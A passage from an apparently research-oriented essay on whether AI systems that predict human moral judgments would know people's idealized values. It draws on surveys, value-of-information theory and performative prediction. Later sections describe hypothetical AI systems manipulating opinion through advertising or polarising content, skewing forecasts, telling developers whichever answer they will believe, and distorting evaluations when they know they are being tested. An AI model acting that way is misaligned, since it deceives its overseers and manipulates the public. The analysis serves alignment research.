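The remaining option is the procedure they would choose if they were idealized, which is circular. Carlsmith considers whether a procedure could qualify by leading to a self that approves of it, but this test is too easy to pass. Suppose a novel turns most of its readers into egoists. Someone who thinks of himself as an altruist may regard the book as brainwashing, but once it had made him an egoist, he would think it had shown him the truth.

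### Agreeing on how to decide

People who disagree about what is right might still agree on how to decide. Researchers tested this in 2022 by surveying about 1,000 Americans, recruited online and not nationally representative. As expected, respondents disagreed on the survey's eight moral questions, which included abortion, eating meat and border controls. About 20% strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45% strongly disagreed.

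More than 80% of the participants thought it unlikely that they would change their mind on a moral belief in the next ten years. Most of those who thought early abortion was not immoral said that strong scientific evidence that the fetus was conscious would not change their view. This is some evidence against the idea that moral disagreement is mostly about facts, though people may be bad at predicting what would persuade them.

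The researchers then asked whether a good social policy is one that comes from each of seven sources: a representative body such as an elected government, world-class experts, maximizing happiness, most people's consent, the agreement of friends and family, thinking "really long" about the issue, or a debate between well-intentioned experts who disagree. They asked about each source in four situations:

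- with no further details
- in a future society whose members are all well-meaning, better educated than today's professors and much cleverer than the cleverest people alive now
- in the same society, when the result is the opposite of the participant's own view
- in the same society, when the result is the opposite of their view on abortion

Average support was highest for the future society and fell when the result went against the participant, most of all on abortion. Even then, participants on average agreed with six of the seven, all except friends and family. The researchers took this as mild evidence that people would accept AI systems that followed a procedure for reflection, even if they would reject systems that followed somebody else's moral beliefs.

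The evidence is modest for several reasons. The researchers point out that people in surveys tend to agree with whatever they read. Most participants also expected each procedure to reach a result closer to their own view, and those who expected this more strongly tended to support the procedure more. Imagining a loss on abortion is also much less painful than actually losing.

More importantly, people can agree on a procedure without agreeing on values. Someone can accept the result of an election and still think the voters were wrong. A shared procedure would give people a policy they could all live with, and a predictor could try to forecast that policy. But it would be predicting a collective decision, which might match the reflective values of hardly any of them.

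The participants also approved of several procedures, and these could give different answers about abortion. They would then have to agree on which one to use, and they might disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about abortion. Two people could also both support "thinking really long" but mean different things by it. One might mean prayer and the other reading philosophy.

### Whether a complete map would be enough

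A defender of the inference can accept all of this and still say that a predictor would know everything worth knowing. Suppose a system had a complete map of where each person would end up under each reflection procedure, or how likely each endpoint was. On a procedural account of morality, the map would contain every fact about the man's idealized values.

The system couldn't store this map as a list, because twenty arguments can be arranged in about 2.4 billion billion orders, even for one person and one set of arguments. The system would need a model of the man that could work out any entry on request.

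The map would be enormously useful. It would show whether the man had one endpoint or many, and which features of a procedure made the difference. It would also show which procedures his various reflective selves would recommend. Suppose it contained these three entries for him:

| Procedure | Where he ends up | What he would then recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years alone with a library | Eats no animal products | Talking with others |
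| Ten years talking with farmers, slaughterhouse workers and his daughter | Eats a little meat from well-kept animals | Talking with others |
| Ten years working on a farm | Eats meat as he always did | Talking with others |

Carlsmith is right that a self's approval of the procedure that produced it gives little reason to trust that procedure. But two of the selves here recommend a procedure that would overturn their own conclusions, which gives the man a much better reason to trust it. The entries could just as easily have shown each self recommending its own procedure, and then the map would not have helped him decide which one to trust.

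The share of procedures on the map that lead the man to vegetarianism depends on how somebody counts them, so even a 70% majority may not show what he would probably value. For example, listing visits to pig, cattle and chicken farms separately would turn one procedure into three and change the percentage without changing anything about him.

A person with a forecast of the endpoints his reflection could reach would still have to decide which ones to care about. On a substantive account, he would also have to find out which endpoint was correct. An altruist might know that reading a certain novel would make him an egoist, for example, and still have to decide whether to read it. Carlsmith describes a friend who was upset by the thought that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self and the procedure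 that led to it, because what he would become under certain conditions is only one more fact for him to respond to.

So the map could contain every fact about where reflection leads and still not single out one set of idealized values. It would settle more where its entries agreed. Carlsmith points out that his possible idealized selves may differ about a great deal, but that none of the remotely plausible ones wants to torture cats or spend its life eating bricks, so doing either would be a mistake by all their standards. A predictor with the map would know these shared values without anyone having to choose a procedure. For the man, they might include a ban on cruel farms but leave open whether painlessly killing a well-kept pig wrongs it.

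## What a predictor with its own goals has reason to work out

Working out even one entry of such a map takes computation, so a system that models people for its own purposes will do it only if it can use the result. For example, people's views on eating pigs would matter to an AI system that ran a pork company and whose only goal was profit, because people buy pork, pass laws about farms and could replace the system, but whether those views were right would make no difference to its plans.

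### When a fact is worth computing

Decision theorists call the benefit of learning something before making a choice its *value of information*. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) illustrates it with a university that predicts its applicants' grades. An applicant's school affects their grades and their gender doesn't, so the predictor gains from knowing the school but not the gender. Similarly, if a customer's past orders already reveal everything the pork company could learn about his next one, the company gains nothing from knowing why he eats pork.

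Bostrom points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that, on this measure, a fact that never affects a decision has no value unless the agent values knowledge for its own sake. If acquiring or storing knowledge takes resources, an agent may prefer to have less of it. He gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

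Agents also gain information by thinking about what they already know, and *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) applies the same idea to that information. A computation is worth doing if it would improve a decision enough to justify the time or energy it uses. According to *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), an agent should stop thinking and act once no remaining computation meets this test.

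Suppose the pork company's system thinks models A and B are equally likely to describe how the share of people who think eating meat is wrong will grow from 50%. It is considering two investments, each of which pays one unit of money for every percentage point of the population that still accepts eating meat in the year it pays out. One pays out in year 10 and costs 40 units, and the other pays out in year 300 and costs 15.

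| | Pays out in year 10 | Pays out in year 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Share who accept eating meat, model A | 45.7% | 10.6% |
| Share who accept eating meat, model B | 46.7% | 23.6% |
| Cost of the investment | 40 | 15 |
| Average profit without knowing which model is true | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| Average profit if the system knows | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| Value of knowing | 0 | 2.2 |

The ten-year investment is profitable under either model, so knowing which is true would not change the decision. The 300-year investment gains 8.6 units under B and loses 4.4 under A. A system that knew which model was true would make this investment only under B, so finding out is worth up to 2.2 units.

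A one-point gap can matter when a decision is close. If the ten-year investment had cost 46.2 units, it would have gained half a unit under B and lost half a unit under A, and knowing which model was true would have been worth a quarter of a unit. The gap between the models grows to 4.5 points after 50 years, 7.7 after 100 and 13 after 300, so the endpoint becomes relevant to more decisions.

A system that discounts the future has less reason to predict so far ahead. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 2.2 units in year 300 are worth about 0.0003 units today. A patient system may be able to wait instead of predicting. A company that could postpone its decision for a few decades might then be able to tell A from B with an ordinary poll. Predicting the distant future is most useful when a decision has very long-lasting effects and the system has to make it now.

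### Four purposes and their horizons

The company's system could have several reasons to predict moral judgments, and most of them don't call for idealized ones.

| Purpose | Judgments that matter | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipating objections and laws | Actual judgments of customers, campaigners and legislators | One to a few years |
| Winning the approval of present judges | Actual judgments of the people who assess the system | Until they last review it |
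| Planning over centuries | Actual judgments of later generations | Decades to centuries |
| Agreeing terms that people would still accept after long thought | Judgments after reflection, if people will do the reflecting or insist on knowing its result | As long as they can withdraw |

To anticipate next year's laws, the system needs to predict which farming practices will cause a scandal and how legislators will vote. The judgments people would reach on full reflection could mislead it. If people would ban pig farms on reflection but parliament won't consider a ban for decades, a company that closed its farms now would lose money to its competitors.

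A system that depends on its developers' approval needs to predict the verdicts they will give, including those they reach when tired or misinformed. If a developer's quick verdict differs from his considered view, the system gets a worse rating for acting on the considered view. If the developers re-examine old decisions with more time and evidence, the system also has reason to predict those later verdicts, but not what the developers would conclude after the last review.

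A system that plans over centuries has a reason to forecast where people's moral views will actually end up. In the version of model A where most converts are fitting in with friends, the company's sales depend on the 91% who eventually object to eating meat. The 33% who would object without social pressure would matter only if people arranged to reflect without that pressure and then acted on their conclusions.

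Bargaining provides the clearest reason to work out what people would value on reflection. Suppose the company offers to give every pig more space if campaigners stop seeking a ban. If the campaigners can withdraw whenever they change their minds, the company gains by finding terms they will still accept after years of thought. They might also refuse to sign until somebody shows them that they wouldn't regret it.

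Even then, the system only has to find out whether these campaigners would accept these terms, a much narrower question than what they would value overall. It also has to predict only the reflection they will actually do. If they couldn't withdraw after signing, the system would have no reason of its own to ask whether they would later regret it, though it might still want to know what would persuade them to sign.

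### Changing people instead of forecasting them

A system that can influence people may not need to know what views they would otherwise reach. Everitt and colleagues describe an algorithm that recommends posts to get as many clicks as possible. Its designers want it to learn the user's interests, but it could also show polarising posts that change the user's opinions and make the clicks more predictable. Everitt and colleagues call this an *instrumental control incentive*, meaning that the system can serve its goal by influencing something, in this case the user's opinions.

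Each year, the pork company could run advertisements that persuade an additional 0.9% of those who think eating meat is wrong to drop that view. Under model A, the total lapse rate would rise to 1%, equal to the conversion rate, and the share who object would stay at 50%. Under model B, the lapse rate would rise to 1.2% and the share who object would fall to about 45%. At least half the population would still accept eating meat under either model, so the 300-year investment would be profitable. If the advertisements were cheap, the company would no longer gain anything by finding out which model was true.

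The company would still have to predict how people respond to advertisements. But it could do this from short trials and adjust the campaign if opinion drifted the wrong way, without working out where opinion would go if there were no campaign.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A predictor can influence people without intending to. If a widely trusted system announces that most people will come to oppose eating meat, some listeners will treat the announcement as evidence and change their minds. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it affects the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast can also make its predicted outcome less likely. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example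 of a disease forecast that may look wrong in hindsight because it led officials to take drastic action.

Perdomo and colleagues define a model as *performatively stable* if it best predicts the outcomes that result from its own use, so retraining it on those outcomes would produce the same model. They illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast, and the same formula can describe moral opinion.

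Suppose that 62% of people would accept some moral view after reflecting undisturbed, and that publishing a forecast above 50% raises acceptance by a quarter of a point for each point above 50%. If the system publishes 62%, acceptance reaches 65%. If it then updates its forecast to 65%, acceptance reaches 65.75%. Repeating this brings both the forecast and acceptance to 66%, where they stay. The forecast is then exactly right, and comparing it with the outcome would not reveal that people left to themselves would have settled at 62%.

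If the influence were stronger, so that each one-point rise in the forecast raised opinion by more than a point, every update would push the forecast higher until it reached 100%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges when the influence is weak enough and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions, and that it can fail to converge otherwise.

A stable forecast can have larger errors than an unstable one. Suppose the system gives each person a probability of accepting the view, and its error is the average squared difference between that probability and the result (1 if the person accepts, 0 if not). If it announces 66%, then 66% accept and the error is 0.224. If it announces 74%, only 68% accept, but the error falls to 0.221 because individuals are easier to predict when more of them agree. A system that minimises its errors and can account for its own influence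 would therefore overstate how many people will accept the view.

Social scientists worried about these effects long before machine learning. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. In the 1950s, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that some forecasts remain accurate after publication. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that an algorithm can find such forecasts efficiently without knowing in advance how people will react. If the algorithm gives a group of people a 70% chance of some outcome, that outcome will happen for about 70% of them.

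These forecasts can still reveal nothing about how people differ. Suppose half of a group would accept a view after reflection and the other half would reject it. The system tells every member that they have a 50% chance of accepting it, so they treat the question as a toss-up and pick sides at random. About half accept it, as forecast, but the system never knew which people would have accepted it on reflection. Perdomo notes that someone who saw only the outcomes could believe that the system wasn't influencing people and was "just a great predictor".

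Language models already contribute to the moral discussions they learn from. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn from text that users have written under the models' influence. It argues that this could entrench false beliefs. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, it finds that the range of concepts in users' messages dropped after new GPT versions were released and stayed lower. A new version may also attract different users or uses, so the drop does not prove that the models narrowed anyone's thinking. But if the loop operates, a model's record of predicting moral opinion would partly measure its own influence.

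### Why a capable system might work it out anyway

A defender of the inference can accept the value-of-information argument but reply that it applies mainly to systems for which each computation has a high cost. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, prove that the number of computations an ideal reasoner should expect to perform is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. For the 300-year investment, perfect information is worth 2.2 units. If simulating how one person's views develop costs 0.1 units, the system should expect to simulate at most 22 people. If it costs 0.0001 units, the limit is 22,000. Simulating a thousand people would be enough to estimate opinion in year 300 to within about three percentage points, if the simulation also captured how people influence one another.

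When computing power is abundant, even a tiny chance that an answer will matter can justify working it out. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. It might then keep checking them indefinitely, because each check slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded and it has no better use for its resources. A system with spare computing power might similarly explore what people would value on reflection, in case it ever had to negotiate with them.

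The ability to work out the endpoint might also come with general skill at modelling people. Richens and colleagues argue that the model an agent learns for one set of goals could, in principle, serve any other well-defined goal. Cifuentes strengthens their result by proving that less general agents contain enough information to reconstruct such a model. To sell pork and negotiate contracts, the pork company's system may have learned how people respond to evidence, pressure and one another. If so, it may also be able to simulate them reflecting under good conditions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a model has to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose, but many properties will be relevant to a system with a wide range of purposes.

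A system that expects to exist for centuries and barely discounts the future would also have more uses for knowing what people would value on reflection. It might have to choose sites for cities or agree to a constitution that later generations would find hard to change. It couldn't wait to see how opinion developed before deciding, and a mistake about people's eventual values could have bad consequences for a very long time.

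These are good reasons to expect that a very capable system could work out a great deal about reflection, but weaker reasons to expect that it will have done so. Hay and colleagues' formula gives an upper limit, which is zero if the information is worth nothing, however cheap the computation becomes. Computing power also has other uses, so a simulation that costs almost nothing to run may still displace a more profitable one.

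Greater capability could also make the answer less useful to the predictor. A system powerful enough to simulate humanity's reflection might be able to carry out its plans without anyone's consent, and people's judgments would then hardly affect it. A system has the most reason to work out idealized values if it can do so easily but still needs people's long-term cooperation.

Even a system with plenty of computing power would have to choose which reflection procedure to simulate. If it expected to negotiate with people, it would simulate the kind of reflection they were likely to carry out. That might be ten years of public argument amid the company's advertising, which few people would accept as a definition of their idealized values.

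### An answer the system could compute but hasn't

Richens and colleagues say that their theorem does not show whether an agent uses its model of the environment to plan, or what the agent can be said to know. A system could therefore have everything it needs to compute the endpoint of a person's moral deliberation without ever having computed it.

This matters to developers who hope to find people's idealized values inside a system and make them its goal. If the pork company's system has negotiated with campaigners, developers who inspect it may find an answer about the terms of that settlement. On other questions it may have no answer, and developers might mistake its representation of what people will say next year for a representation of what they would say on reflection. Both would imply that torturing pigs for fun is wrong, so testing uncontroversial cases wouldn't distinguish them.

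Developers could instead ask the system to do the computation, but then they would have to trust its answer. Suppose they ask whether people would approve of pig farming on reflection, and plan to close the farms if the answer is no. A system with its own goals then has a reason to work out which answer the developers will believe, because knowing this can help it achieve those goals. It only needs to forecast how a few people will react over a few days, which is much easier than simulating decades of reflection. The developers would have no outcome to check the answer against, and if they published it, people might come to agree with it just because it was published.

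Developers could in principle use Richens and colleagues' method to extract the system's model of how people respond to arguments, then run the reflection themselves instead of asking the system for its conclusions. The method assumes that the agent is really trying to achieve the goals it is given, so a system that knew why the developers were testing it could make choices that distort the extracted model.

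Developers could also give the system a reason to do the computation by rewarding it for correctly forecasting what volunteers conclude after long thought. They could keep the forecasts secret to avoid influencing the volunteers. The system would then gain by modelling careful reflection, but only up to the number of hours the volunteers were willing to spend thinking.
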